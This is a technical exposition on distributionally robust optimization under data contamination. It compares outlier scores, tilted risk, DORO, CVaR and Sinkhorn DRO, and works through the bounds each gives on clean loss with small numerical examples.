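In their classification experiments, Wang and colleagues use a squared distance for both the score, h(ξ) = λ₂‖ξ − ξ̄‖², and the transport cost. The hinge and logistic losses grow at most linearly, so any positive λ₂ reduces the weight of outliers that are far enough away, but nearer ones can still gain weight. If we ignore the movement of points, the loss can exceed the score by up to about ‖θ‖²/(4λ₂), at a distance of ‖θ‖/(2λ₂). With ‖θ‖ = 10 and λ₂ = 1, as in the logistic experiments, this maximum is about 25, at a distance of 5, and a badly placed point can gain weight anywhere within about 10 units of the centre.

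A quadratic score also makes the adversary move clean points. If we ignore the loss, the adversary best balances score against transport cost by moving each point a fraction λ₂/(λ + λ₂) of the way to the centre. This fraction is 9% when λ = 10 and λ₂ = 1, but 44% when λ = 5 and λ₂ = 4. The model then trains on data shrunk towards the centre, and points at the edge of the clean data also lose weight.

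That may explain why a stronger score did not help in logistic regression. At λ = 5, the loss on the clean distribution rose from 0.269 to 0.388, 0.440 and 0.613 as λ₂ went from 0.1 to 0.4, 1 and 4, with the same pattern at λ = 10 and 15. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 94% throughout. Wang and colleagues did not report a run with λ₂ = 0 for this task, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the score.

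### Reversing the sign

Instead of adding a score, one can make the weights fall as the loss rises. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the objective

(1/t) log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(t ℓ(θ, ζᵢ)) ],

where t is called the tilt. A positive tilt t = 1/τ gives the log-sum-exp of the KL adversary without movement. A negative tilt gives badly fitted points less weight. In the ten-point example, t = −0.1 reduces the outlier's weight to 0.015 and gives an objective of 1.90, with no need for a score.

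The Gibbs formula explains the reversal. With t = −1/τ, the objective equals

min over w of { Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ, ζᵢ) + τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) }.

The weights now minimise the loss, with the same KL penalty on reweighting. This is the min-min problem that Blanchet and colleagues associate with robust statistics.

A negative tilt gives up DRO's protection of minorities, and it also makes the training problem non-convex, even when the loss is convex in θ. For the earlier ten readings, nine of them 0 and one of them 100, with squared error and τ = 10, the objective has its lowest value, about 1.05, near θ = 0 and a local minimum of 23 near θ = 100. A descent method that starts near 100 will stay there. Subtracting an outlier score instead keeps a convex objective convex.

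### DORO

Zhai and colleagues wanted to keep DRO's protection of minorities while ignoring errors, so their method DORO combines optimism with pessimism. The DORO risk is

min over P′ of { DRO risk of P′ }, where P̂ = (1 − ε)P′ + ε · (any distribution).

The minimum discards the share ε of the data whose removal lowers the DRO risk most, normally the points with the highest losses, and the DRO adversary then reweights the rest. In the ten-point example, ε = 0.1 removes the outlier. The other nine losses are all 1, so the risk is 1 however the adversary reweights them.

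In practice, the algorithm works on small batches of data. At each step it calculates the losses under the current model, leaves out the ε fraction of points with the highest losses, computes the DRO objective on the rest and updates the model. A point left out at one step can count at the next. The user must choose ε, which should be at least the true contamination fraction. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy on the worst-off group first rose and then fell as ε increased, with the best result at ε = 0.005.

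The weakness is that the method uses the current model to identify outliers. Suppose six readings are 0 and four are 100, and we estimate the mean with ε = 0.4. Starting from the ordinary average of 40, the method drops the four 100s and arrives at 0. Starting from 60, it drops four of the zeros, moves to the average of the rest, 66.7, and stays there. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes the more general criticism that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its heuristic filtering can fail even at estimating a mean.

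The same paper finds DORO's theoretical guarantee weak. In its simplest form, the guarantee bounds the excess risk by a constant times √ε if the loss has a finite second moment. For estimating a mean under squared error, the excess risk is the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean, so the distance is at most of order ε^(1/4). Established robust estimators achieve order ε^(3/4) under comparable assumptions. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 0.32 and 0.03.

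Optimistic filtering has nevertheless proved useful beyond strict worst-case methods. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) develops a smooth method based on economic models of ambiguity aversion, which does not optimise for a single worst case. The method still tends to overemphasise outliers, so the paper adds a DORO-style layer that filters out the worst-fitting share ε of the data. The convergence result assumes that this filtering removes the outliers' destabilising effect as the sample grows.

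### Why contaminated data cannot settle the choice

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how much to distrust a high loss: λ₂ for the score, t for the tilt and ε for DORO. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can always determine this correctly from the data. They compare two models on data that have two possible explanations.

In the ten-point example, model A has a loss of 1 on nine points and 21 on the tenth, while model B has a loss of 5 on all ten. Suppose the user cares about the average loss on the worst-fitting fifth of cases. If the tenth point is an error, the clean loss is 1 for A and 5 for B, so A is better. If it represents a real tenth of the population, the loss is (21 + 1)/2 = 11 for A and 5 for B, so B is better. The data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which model is better. Picking B adds 4 to the loss if the point is an error, and picking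 A adds 6 if it is real.

Knowledge from outside the data limits the damage by restricting how extreme a genuine group can be. Suppose the 2k-th moment of the loss on clean data, E[ℓ^(2k)], is at most σ^(2k). A genuine group of size ε can then have a loss of at most σε^(−1/(2k)), and the unavoidable error on the worst-fitting share is of order σε^(1 − 1/(2k)). At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying σ is 0.1 for k = 1 and 0.03 for k = 2, so a stronger assumption about the tails gives a smaller error. The exact minimiser of the DORO risk achieves an error of this order, though the batch algorithm may not find that minimiser.

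Nietert and colleagues study outliers combined with small shifts of the clean points. In their setting, the user must know the size of the shifts and either the contamination fraction ε or the spread of the clean data, up to constant factors. If both ε and the spread are unknown, the user cannot tell outliers from normal points. For example, a reading 10 units from the rest is suspicious if the clean spread is 1 but ordinary if the spread is 10. If ε is known, the user can find the spread by doubling a guess until the training problem has a solution. Upper bounds on all the quantities also work, but they loosen the guarantee.

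Wang and colleagues cite both papers for their claim that model selection needs prior knowledge. The DORO paper's discussion of model selection concerns a different unknown: which groups the user wants to protect. On CelebA, the DORO version of CVaR reached 72% accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups when Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose among the trained models. With three selection rules that used no group labels, it reached between 40% and 45%, no better than ordinary training under the same rules. For outliers, the two-explanations proof and the analysis by Nietert's team support the claim better.

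*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) chooses a negative tilt from the data by evaluating bounds on the model's error. But the bounds assume that the loss has a bounded moment of order 1 + s, for some s between 0 and 1. A finite sample cannot confirm this, because a rare group with an enormous loss may not appear in it.

Wang and colleagues advise a larger λ₂ the more the user trusts the outlier score h, and λ₂ = 0 if there is no reliable knowledge, in which case they consider good performance impossible. They don't recommend a specific value, and the threshold ‖θ̄‖ depends on the coefficients that the user is trying to learn. After training, the user can compare λ₂ with the length of the fitted θ̄. If λ₂ is smaller, a distant outlier in an unfavorable direction may have shaped the model despite the score.

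## What does the dual value guarantee about loss on clean data?

The dual value plus two terms that depend on the clean distribution P* is an upper bound on a model's expected loss under P*. This follows in a few lines from the duality results of Wang and colleagues. The bound alone does not imply that the trained model is nearly as good as the best model for clean data, that more data removes the effect of the outliers, or that the size of the outliers stops mattering.

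### Two upper bounds

For a fixed λ, the log-sum-exp G(λ) is the supremum over all P of E_P[ℓ − h] − λ UW(P‖P̂). A supremum is at least as large as the value at any particular P, including P*. Rearranging gives

E_P*[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ G(λ) + λ UW(P*‖P̂) + E_P*[h(ξ)].

For the constrained problem, the user assumes that UW(P*‖P̂) ≤ ρ. The adversary could then have chosen P*, so the clean value of ℓ − h is at most the worst case, which is at most the dual value:

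E_P*[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + G(λ) } + E_P*[h(ξ)].

Both bounds need only weak duality, and they hold for all models at once because the distance from P̂ to P* does not depend on θ. They therefore apply to the trained model, even though it was trained on the same data. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) stress this point in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, because a bound that holds only for a model fixed in advance can fail for the one an optimiser picks.

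In the ten-point example (nine losses of 1, an outlier with a loss of 21, τ = 10), suppose P* is the clean sample and the adversary moves nothing. The true clean loss is then 1. Deleting the outlier adds 10 · log(1/0.9) = 1.05 to the bound. Without a score, G is 5.94 and the bound is 6.99. With a score of 30 at the outlier and 0 elsewhere, G is 0.35 and the bound is 1.40.

The Gibbs formula explains the difference. When the adversary only reweights, the bound exceeds the clean loss by exactly τ KL(clean sample‖w*), where w* is the adversary's weighting. If the clean points all have the same loss and score, this equals

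τ log(1/(1 − w)),

where w is the weight that the adversary gives to the outlier. A weight of 0.45 makes the bound too high by 5.99, and a weight of 0.04 makes it too high by 0.40. As the score at the outlier grows, w tends to zero and the bound tends to 1, the true clean loss. If the losses or scores of the clean points differ, the adversary also reweights those points, and this adds to the gap even when there are no outliers.

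### Which terms the user can calculate

| Term in the bound | How the user gets it |
|---|---|
| G(λ) | Calculate it from the training data, finding the best destination for each point |
| λβ log(1/(1 − ε)), for deleting the outliers | Assume an upper limit on the contamination fraction ε |
| λ · OT(P*, clean sample), for sampling error and shift | Make assumptions about P* |
| E_P*[h] | Make assumptions about P* or use trusted clean data |

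The two middle rows together bound λ UW(P*‖P̂), as shown earlier. The transport row is the hardest to fill in. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets out the standard calculation for independent samples in m dimensions. If E[exp(‖ξ‖^a)] is finite for some a > 1, then with probability at least 1 − α the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is at most

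(log(c₁/α)/(c₂n))^(1/m), for m ≥ 2 and large enough n.

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on that expectation, which is a property of the unknown distribution. In ten dimensions, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as much data.

The KL divergence alone, without the transport cost, does not guarantee the bound either. Liu and colleagues give an example with data uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. For any KL ball radius, there is a continuous loss for which the bound fails for at least one model with probability one.

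Their own remedy combines the two distances differently. The adversary first moves the sample by at most a small fixed amount s and then reweights it, with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. When the movement is measured by the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which limits how much mass can move further than s, the probability that the bound fails for any model is at most

(8/s)^N · exp(−rn),

where r is the KL radius and N is the number of balls of radius s/2 needed to cover the data space. Liu and colleagues state that a bound of the same form holds for the Wasserstein distance. For a fixed s, the radius r can shrink like 1/n whatever the dimension. But N itself grows exponentially with the dimension. Covering a unit cube in ten dimensions with balls of radius 0.25 takes at least 411,000 of them, so at s = 0.5 the formula gives no guarantee until rn exceeds about 1.1 million. The proof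 also assumes a sample without outliers.

Adding a constant to h lowers G by that constant and raises the score term E_P*[h] by the same amount, so only differences in the score matter. But the user still has to know how the score behaves on clean data. Since h is never negative, its average over the clean sample is at most its average over all the data divided by 1 − ε. In the example, the score of 30 makes the average over all the data 3, so the clean average is at most 3/0.9 = 3.33, and the bound rises from 1.40 to 4.73. To get back to 1.40, the user has to assume that the suspicious point is the outlier.

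### Why the bound is loose without a score

The bound stays loose even when λ is optimised. The smallest ball that contains the clean sample also lets the adversary raise the outlier's weight to about 0.26, which gives an expected loss of 1 + 0.26 · 20 ≈ 6.2. By strong duality, no choice of λ can bring the bound below this value.

When the contamination fraction ε is small, this radius lets the adversary multiply the outliers' share by almost e (about 2.72). The bound then weights the outliers' excess loss nearly three times as heavily as ordinary training does, although the user enlarged the set only to include a distribution without outliers.

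Some looseness is unavoidable because, without outside knowledge, the outlier could be one of the nine points with a loss of 1, and the point with a loss of 21 could be genuine. The clean loss would then be (21 + 8)/9 ≈ 3.22, so a bound that is valid in both cases must be at least that high. The rest of the looseness comes from the KL ball. The next table shows what happens as the outlier's loss grows and the clean loss stays at 1.

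| Outlier's loss | Average training loss | Lowest bound valid without outside knowledge | Bound from the KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 101 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 27.2 |
| 1,001 | 101.0 | 112.1 | 262.5 |

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) proves a similar lower limit for a harsher kind of corruption, in which each corrupt record has replaced a genuine one that could have been anywhere. A bound that holds for every possible clean distribution must then allow for the lost records having the largest possible loss. In the example, if that loss is 21, the nine worst-fitting points contribute 2.9 and the lost record contributes 2.1, so no valid bound is below 5.0.

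Their method attains this limit by giving high-loss points more influence, which they acknowledge runs counter to robust statistics. In their view, removing suspected outliers is sound only under structural conditions on the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance. The outlier score h provides such a condition.

### The radius that a fixed multiplier implies

A user who trains with a fixed λ does not choose a radius. In their paper on federated learning, Wang and colleagues show that the penalised solution is still the exact worst case for some radius, which the user can calculate afterwards.

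Fix a model, let P_λ be the worst-case distribution of the penalised problem, and let r = UW(P_λ‖P̂) be its distance from the data. For any other distribution P within that distance,

E_P[L] ≤ G(λ) + λ UW(P‖P̂) ≤ G(λ) + λr = E_{P_λ}[L].

The last step holds because P_λ attains the supremum that defines G(λ). Since P_λ is itself within the radius, it is the worst distribution there. Rearranging the same equation gives the radius without a separate transport calculation:

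r = (E_{P_λ}[L] − G(λ))/λ.

In the ten-point example with λ = 10, β = 1 and no score, the worst-case loss is 10.02, so the radius is r = (10.02 − 5.94)/10 = 0.408. This exceeds the 0.105 needed to reach the clean sample, so 10.02 is a valid bound on the clean loss, though looser than the 6.99 above. With λ = 20, the radius is 0.073 and the ball no longer contains the clean sample. The penalised bound still holds and gives 4.17 + 20 · 0.105 = 6.28.

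The radius depends on the model as well as on λ, so two models trained with the same multiplier have guarantees over different sets. If a model has a loss of 5 on all ten points, the adversary gains nothing by reweighting them, and the radius is zero. The model's loss is 5 under every reweighting of the data, so a small radius does not necessarily mean that the model is fragile. In the federated setting, the certificate also holds only for fixed client weights.

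### Excess risk

A bound on the clean loss can rank models wrongly if it is looser for some than for others. On clean data, the loss of model A from the ten-point example is 4 lower than that of model B, which has a loss of 5 on every point. Without a score, the penalised bounds are 6.99 for A and 6.05 for B, so training selects B, with an excess risk of 4. With a score of 30 at the outlier, the bounds are 1.40 for A and 5.06 for B, so training selects A.

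Neither paper by Wang and colleagues contains a theorem on excess risk, which they only measure in experiments. But the certificate implies a simple bound. Let θ̂ be the model that minimises G(λ), and let θ* be the best model for clean data. Training ensures that G is no larger at θ̂ than at θ*, and so

E_P*[ℓ(θ̂, ξ)] ≤ G(λ) at θ* + λ UW(P*‖P̂) + E_P*[h].

Subtracting the clean loss of θ* from both sides shows that the trained model's excess risk is at most the gap between the certificate and the clean loss at the best clean model. In the example, this gap is 5.99 without a score and 0.40 with a score of 30, which is small enough to rule out model B.

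To turn this into a guarantee, the user needs a score that keeps the adversary's weight on the outliers low when the model is θ*. A low weight under the trained model is not enough, because the adversary also gives outliers little weight when the model has fitted them. Nietert and colleagues prove excess-risk bounds under explicit assumptions about the clean data, but for a different objective.

### What more data achieves

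The convergence theorems in the two papers by Wang and colleagues concern the number of optimisation steps on a fixed dataset. Birrell and Shen study what happens as the dataset grows. Their results cover Birrell and Ebrahimi's wider class of distances, and Birrell and Shen check that the KL divergence satisfies the conditions of those results.

Suppose that n points are drawn independently from a population P. Let V(P) be the lowest worst-case loss that any model achieves over the ball around P, and V(P̂) the same for the ball around the sample. For any tolerance δ > 0, the probability that V(P) exceeds V(P̂) by more than R + δ is at most

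exp(−2nδ²/B²) + exp(−2nδ²/(BK)²) + Σ_y exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²),

and the same limit applies to the opposite error. Here B is the largest possible loss, p_y is the share of class y in the population, and p₀ is any positive number below the smallest of those shares. R measures how rich the class of models is and, for suitable costs and model classes, shrinks like √(log n/n). None of the error terms depends on the radius.

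With the KL divergence, K can be as small as exp(M)/p₀, where M is the largest finite transport cost. In the scaling of UW, M is the largest finite cost divided by β, so this K grows exponentially in 1/β and a small β makes the guarantee much weaker. With two equally common classes, p₀ = 0.4, B = 1 and δ = 0.1, bringing the middle term below 5% takes about 6,900 points if M = 1 and about 21 million if M = 5.

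A companion theorem shows that, with high probability, the trained model's worst-case loss around the population exceeds the lowest that any model can achieve by at most 2R + δ, plus any optimisation error. This bound applies to excess worst-case loss, not excess clean loss.

The theorems assume that the loss lies between 0 and B and is Lipschitz in the inputs, and that finitely many models can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy. The adversary may move any input to any other at a bounded cost but may not change its label. There must be finitely many labels, so the theorems cover classification but not regression, which Birrell and Shen name as the main drawback. An outlier score h fits these conditions if it is bounded, Lipschitz and fixed before the user sees the data, because adding a constant makes ℓ − h non-negative. A score centred on a mean estimated from the same data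 is not fixed in advance.

The theorems contain no model of outliers, so if a tenth of the population consists of outliers, P includes them, and the sample value converges to the worst case around that contaminated population. In the ten-point example without a score, the bound would still be 6.2 with ten million points in the same proportions.

The theory does help with the transport term. Suppose the population follows Huber's model, with P* as its clean part. The density of P* relative to P is then at most 1/(1 − ε), so UW(P*‖P) is at most β log(1/(1 − ε)), with no sampling error at all. Birrell and Shen's proof bounds the difference between the sample and population duals for all models and all λ at once. With high probability, therefore,

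E_P*[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ (dual value at ρ = β log(1/(1 − ε))) + R + δ + E_P*[h].

For classification, the transport term then shrinks like √(log n/n) instead of n^(−1/d). The argument fails if someone chooses the outliers after seeing the clean sample, because the training points are then no longer independent draws from one population.

### Whether the size of the outliers matters

Without a score, the bound grows in proportion to the outlier's loss, as the table above shows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* criticizes outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO for the same weakness, because its objective resembles CVaR and so remains sensitive to extreme points.

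For absolute-error regression, a strong enough score keeps the excess-risk bound above finite however extreme the outliers are, as long as the estimated centre ξ̄ stays in a bounded region. Suppose the score is λ₂‖ξ − ξ̄‖, and let θ̄* be the vector (θ*, −1), where θ* is the best clean model. If λ₂ is at least ‖θ̄*‖, the threshold from the previous section, an outlier's adversarial loss under θ* never exceeds |θ̄* · ξ̄|, wherever the outlier lies. This is enough to keep the excess-risk bound finite because that bound depends on G only at θ*. When λ₂ is strictly larger than ‖θ̄*‖, the bound tightens as the outliers move away from ξ̄.

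The guarantee is still weak at the settings Wang and colleagues used, λ = 10, β = 6 and λ₂ = 5 with 10% outliers. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1, the centre is estimated exactly and the clean sample is very large. If the outliers are infinitely far away, the bound on excess risk is about 0.1. If they are at the centre, where their score is zero, the adversary gives them 13% of the weight and the bound is about 8, because the temperature of 60 multiplies the whole gap. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of only 0.80.

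For a realistic sample, the certificate also includes the transport term. With 80 training points in ten dimensions, the n^(−1/d) rate and λ = 10 make this term about 6.5, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues measured an excess risk of 0.060 at that sample size, so the certificate does not explain how well the method performed.

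## How do other methods mix reweighting, transport and outlier removal?

The log-sum-exp arises because the adversary may reweight the training points in any way, with a KL penalty for doing so. Other methods cap the reweighting instead of penalizing it, or apply the KL term to something other than the weights. Either change alters the dual, which determines how much weight an outlier can get.

### Deleting a fixed share of the data

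Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, the method of Nietert and colleagues, gives the adversary a deletion quota. In the version they compute, the adversary may delete up to a share ε of the data for free, rescale the rest and then move it within a transport budget. No training point can end up with a weight above 1/((1 − ε)n). The final distribution P must also satisfy a moment bound,

E_P[‖ξ − ξ̄‖²] ≤ σ²,

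where ξ̄ is the trimmed mean described earlier and σ is an upper limit on the spread of the clean data around it. For a p-Wasserstein budget ρ, the worst-case loss equals

min over μ, λ ≥ 0 of { μσ² + λρᵖ + CVaR[f] }, with
f(ζ) = sup over ξ of { ℓ(θ, ξ) − μ‖ξ − ξ̄‖² − λ‖ξ − ζ‖ᵖ }.

Here CVaR[f] is the average of f over the 1 − ε share of the training points where f is largest.

The function f is an adversarial loss, and the moment bound becomes a quadratic outlier score μ‖ξ − ξ̄‖². In the method of Wang and colleagues, the user sets the strength of the score. Here the minimisation sets it, and the objective includes the term μσ². This term replaces E_P*[h] in the certificate for clean loss, because the clean distribution satisfies the moment bound and so its average score is at most μσ².

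The quota alone does not remove outliers, because the adversary uses it to delete the points with the lowest f. In the earlier example, nine of the ten readings are 0 and one is 100. With squared error, ε = 0.1, a centre of 0 and no movement, the adversary deletes one of the zeros. This raises the weight of the 100 from 0.10 to 0.11 and the estimate from ERM's 10 to 11.1. With a moment bound of σ = 1, the weight w of the 100 must satisfy 10,000w ≤ 1, and the estimate falls to 0.01. The bound has no effect once σ reaches 33.3.

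*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* proves the general version of this failure. When the transport budget is zero and σ grows without limit, the objective tends to the CVaR of the ordinary loss, which discards the best-fitting points. The paper also objects that, for estimating a mean under squared error with a 1-Wasserstein budget, the worst case is infinite for every estimate, but its calculation omits the moment bound in Nietert and colleagues' definition. With the bound, the expected squared error of an estimate θ is at most (‖θ − ξ̄‖ + σ)². Nietert and colleagues' theorems do not cover this case, because they require the loss to grow no faster than the p-th power of the distance, and here p = 1.

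### Why the excess-risk bound is close to the best possible

Nietert and colleagues show that the excess risk, as with the log-sum-exp certificate, is at most the gap between the worst-case and clean losses of θ*, the best model for clean data.

If the loss of θ* has Lipschitz constant K, this gap is at most K times the largest 1-Wasserstein distance from the clean distribution to any other distribution in the set. The moment bound limits that distance, because two distributions of limited spread that share most of their mass cannot be far apart. For clean data with a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess risk is at most a constant times

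K(ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the dimension of the data. The location of the outliers does not appear. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the outlier term √(dε) is 0.32. If the clean data have tails as light as a Gaussian's, the term becomes ε√(d + log(1/ε)), which is 0.04.

A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve the rate in general. For any K, there is a family of regression problems on which every training method has excess risk at least a constant times K(ρ + √(dε)) for some clean distribution and some permitted corruption of it.

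If the loss of θ* depends on the data only through k linear combinations, the rate improves from √(dε) to √(kε), again with a matching lower bound. For absolute-error regression, k = 1. But the radius must still cover the sampling error, which is of order √d · n^(−1/d). For 10,000 points in ten dimensions, that is about 1.3 ignoring constants, which is more than the outlier term √(dε) = 1 at ε = 0.1.

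The method needs ε as an input because ε sets the cap on the weights. Setting ε too low can leave the clean distribution outside the set, which voids the guarantee, and setting it too high loosens the guarantee. Training with the penalised log-sum-exp does not require ε, but the certificate does.

### The log-sum-exp as a smooth CVaR

Both duals have the form

min over α of { α + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(f(ζᵢ) − α) }.

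For CVaR, φ(t) = max(t, 0)/(1 − ε). For the KL penalty, φ(t) = τ(exp(t/τ) − 1), and minimising over α gives the log-sum-exp. The adversary multiplies the weight of each point ζᵢ by the slope of φ at f(ζᵢ) − α. Under CVaR this factor is 0 when f(ζᵢ) is below α and 1/(1 − ε) when it is above. Under the KL penalty the factor is exp((f(ζᵢ) − α)/τ), which decreases gradually towards zero as f(ζᵢ) falls but has no upper limit.

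Without an outlier score, the outlier usually has a high f, where CVaR and the exponential differ most. CVaR can raise its weight only to the cap, while the exponential can raise it much further. A large enough score moves the outlier to the low end, where CVaR gives it no weight and the exponential shrinks its weight toward zero. The next table compares the two in the ten-point example (nine losses of 1, an outlier with a loss of 21), with τ = 10, ε = 0.1 and no movement. The score is zero at the nine ordinary points, and the log-sum-exp bound includes the 1.05 for deleting the outlier. The true clean loss is 1.

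| Score at the outlier | Outlier's weight, CVaR | Bound, CVaR | Outlier's weight, log-sum-exp | Bound, log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.22 | 0.45 | 6.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.11 | 0.23 | 3.64 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.40 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.02 |

CVaR gives the tighter bound in every row, and its bound of 3.22 without a score is the lowest that requires no outside knowledge to be valid. However, the outlier's weight drops from the cap to zero at a score of 20, so a small error in the score near that point can switch the weight between these two values. With the log-sum-exp, a small error changes the weight by only a few per cent.

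### Sinkhorn DRO: a logarithm for every data point

Sinkhorn DRO also combines a transport cost with a KL term, but the KL term applies to the whole transport plan. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, use it to generate synthetic outliers and state it in a convenient form. Each training point ζᵢ has a default distribution of destinations Qᵢ, which weights a fixed reference measure by exp(−c(ξ, ζᵢ)/η) and so favours nearby points. The adversary pays η times the KL divergence between the chosen plan and the default plan. The plan must take exactly 1/n of the mass from every training point. The dual is

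inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λη · (1/n) Σᵢ log E_{ξ∼Qᵢ}[exp(L(θ, ξ)/(λη))] }.

The log-sum-exp of the unbalanced Wasserstein distance has one logarithm, outside the average over the data. The Sinkhorn dual has a separate logarithm for each data point, inside that average, and its exponential weights apply to the possible destinations of a single point.

An example with two training points, A and an outlier B, shows the consequence. The points are 100 apart, and the transport cost is the distance. The loss is 1 at A and 21 at B. The reference measure puts equal mass on the two locations, and λ = 10 with η = β = 1, so the penalty for moving between the two locations far exceeds the gain in loss. The Sinkhorn objective is then (1 + 21)/2 = 11 plus the constant λρ, and B keeps its weight of one half. The log-sum-exp is 15.3, and it raises B's weight to 0.88.

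Subtracting a score of 40 at B lowers its score-adjusted loss to −19 and the Sinkhorn objective to −9. But B still has half the weight, so the gradient with respect to θ is the same as in ordinary training and the score has no effect on the model. In the log-sum-exp, by contrast, B's weight falls to 0.12. Sinkhorn DRO therefore can neither amplify nor discount a distant outlier by reweighting it. Its scores can only influence where each point's mass goes among the destinations within reach.

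With the Sinkhorn distance, the radius needed to reach the clean sample also behaves as it does under plain transport. Suppose 90% of the points lie at one location and the outliers at another, 100 away, with the same reference measure and η = 1. The radius needed is then 10.0 for the Sinkhorn distance, compared with 0.105 for the unbalanced Wasserstein distance with β = 1.

The smallest ordinary Sinkhorn ball contains a smoothed copy of P̂, because even an adversary with no budget sends each point to its default destinations. For example, if the locations 0, 1 and 2 have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the cost is the squared distance, the smoothed weights at η = 1 are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. As η grows, they approach one third each, whatever the data. Guo (2026), in *Forward Tangent-Centered Sinkhorn DRO*, aims to correct this smoothing.

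Guo starts with the Sinkhorn distance and subtracts its tangent plane at P̂. The corrected distance is zero only at P̂, so a radius of zero gives the ordinary training loss. It equals η times the KL divergence between two optimal plans, the one linking P̂ to P and the one linking P̂ to itself. For small η it approaches the plain transport cost, and for large η the distance divided by η approaches KL(P‖P̂). The unbalanced Wasserstein distance has the same two limits but never exceeds either the transport cost or the KL penalty, whereas Guo's distance is always at least η KL(P‖P̂).

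The correction does little for outliers. The dual still has one logarithm per data point, and in the example with outliers 100 away, the corrected distance to the clean sample is 9.89. Guo's results also assume a known, finite set of possible data values and a fixed cost.

### Where the weights must average one

The framework of Blanchet and colleagues, in which every data point carries an adjustable weight w that starts at 1, explains why the logarithm sits in different places. The cost they propose for combining reweighting and movement is

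θ₁ · w · d(ξ, ζ) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1),

where d is a distance between points and θ₁ and θ₂ are positive constants with 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 1.

If the weights have to average one only over the whole dataset, the dual is the log-sum-exp. The match with the unbalanced Wasserstein distance is exact when c = d, θ₁ = 1 + 1/β, θ₂ = 1 + β and the radius ρ is multiplied by θ₁, and the ambiguity sets are then the same too. Splitting a training point into pieces with different weights only increases the KL penalty, so the adversary gives each point a single weight, as in the unbalanced Wasserstein distance.

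The methods differ if the weights must average one at each training point separately. The dual then has a multiplier αᵢ for each point, and minimising over αᵢ gives each point its own logarithm. With the cost above, this logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving f(ζᵢ) for each point, so the objective is the same as in plain transport. Sinkhorn DRO also requires the weights to average one at each training point, but its weights apply to pairs of a training point and a destination, drawn from the default plan. The exponential is therefore averaged over destinations and does not cancel.

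Birrell and Ebrahimi note that, except where the duals agree, neither their framework nor that of Blanchet and colleagues clearly contains the other. Birrell and Ebrahimi's allows Rényi divergences, which depend on the reference distribution in a way that may not fit into a cost per data point, while Blanchet and colleagues' covers Sinkhorn DRO.

Without a score, the framework does not protect against outliers. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the worst-case distribution with a support vector machine, a linear classifier, trained on 32 points in the plane. The adversary gives more weight to points that lie further on the wrong side of the boundary, and it pushes more points across the boundary as the radius grows from 0 to 0.5. It would also give more weight to a mislabelled point deep inside the other class.

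### Smoothed divergences and the direction of KL

Liu, Van Parys and Lam's smoothed divergences put a hard limit on movement instead of penalizing it. Birrell and Ebrahimi note that these divergences are closely related to their own, which combine a transport cost and a reweighting penalty by minimizing over an intermediate distribution.

Suppose both methods reweighted first and used KL in the same direction. With separate budgets, the adversary can use up to s of transport cost and r of KL divergence. The unbalanced Wasserstein ball of radius ρ would then be the union of all the separate-budget sets with s + βr = ρ. With the single radius, the adversary chooses how to divide the budget between transport and reweighting.

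Liu and colleagues, however, move first and swap the arguments of the KL divergence, and this reverses what is cheap for the adversary. Let P′ be the sample after movement. KL(P′‖P) is infinite if P puts no mass on a point where P′ has some, so deleting an outlier is impossible unless the movement limit is large enough to carry it back among the clean points. Placing a share a of new mass anywhere in the data space costs at most log(1/(1 − a)), or 0.105 for a tenth of the mass. When nothing moves, the worst-case loss is

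min over α of { α − e^(−r) · exp( (1/n) Σᵢ log(α − ℓ(θ, ζᵢ)) ) },

where α must be at least the largest loss anywhere in the data space. This suits a user who fears that the sample has missed something. It does not suit one who fears that the sample contains something false. The two methods give the same ambiguity set when r = 0 and the limit applies to the same transport cost, since both then reduce to plain transport.

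### Separating contamination from later shift

The methods so far use one ambiguity set for both outliers in the training data and changes after training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (July 2025) treats the two separately. An adversary inspects N clean samples and replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary points. The learner must minimise the worst-case loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution P*, which is unobserved.

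The paper considers convex, K-Lipschitz losses of a linear score θ · x, such as absolute error or the hinge loss, and lets the later shift change inputs but not labels. The worst-case loss is then E_P*[ℓ] + ρK‖θ‖. The second term accounts for the shift and is a known penalty on θ, so only the clean average loss E_P*[ℓ] has to be estimated from the contaminated data.

The algorithm turns that average into the mean of some vectors. A convex loss is the highest of its tangent lines, so ℓ(u) = max over a of { a · u − ℓ*(a) }, where ℓ* is the convex conjugate of ℓ and the slope a lies between −K and K. For fixed slopes aᵢ, the inputs affect the update of θ only through (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ. Each iteration does the following:

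1. It estimates this mean robustly, by finding the direction in which the vectors vary most and reducing the weight of the points that stretch it.
2. It updates θ with the estimate.
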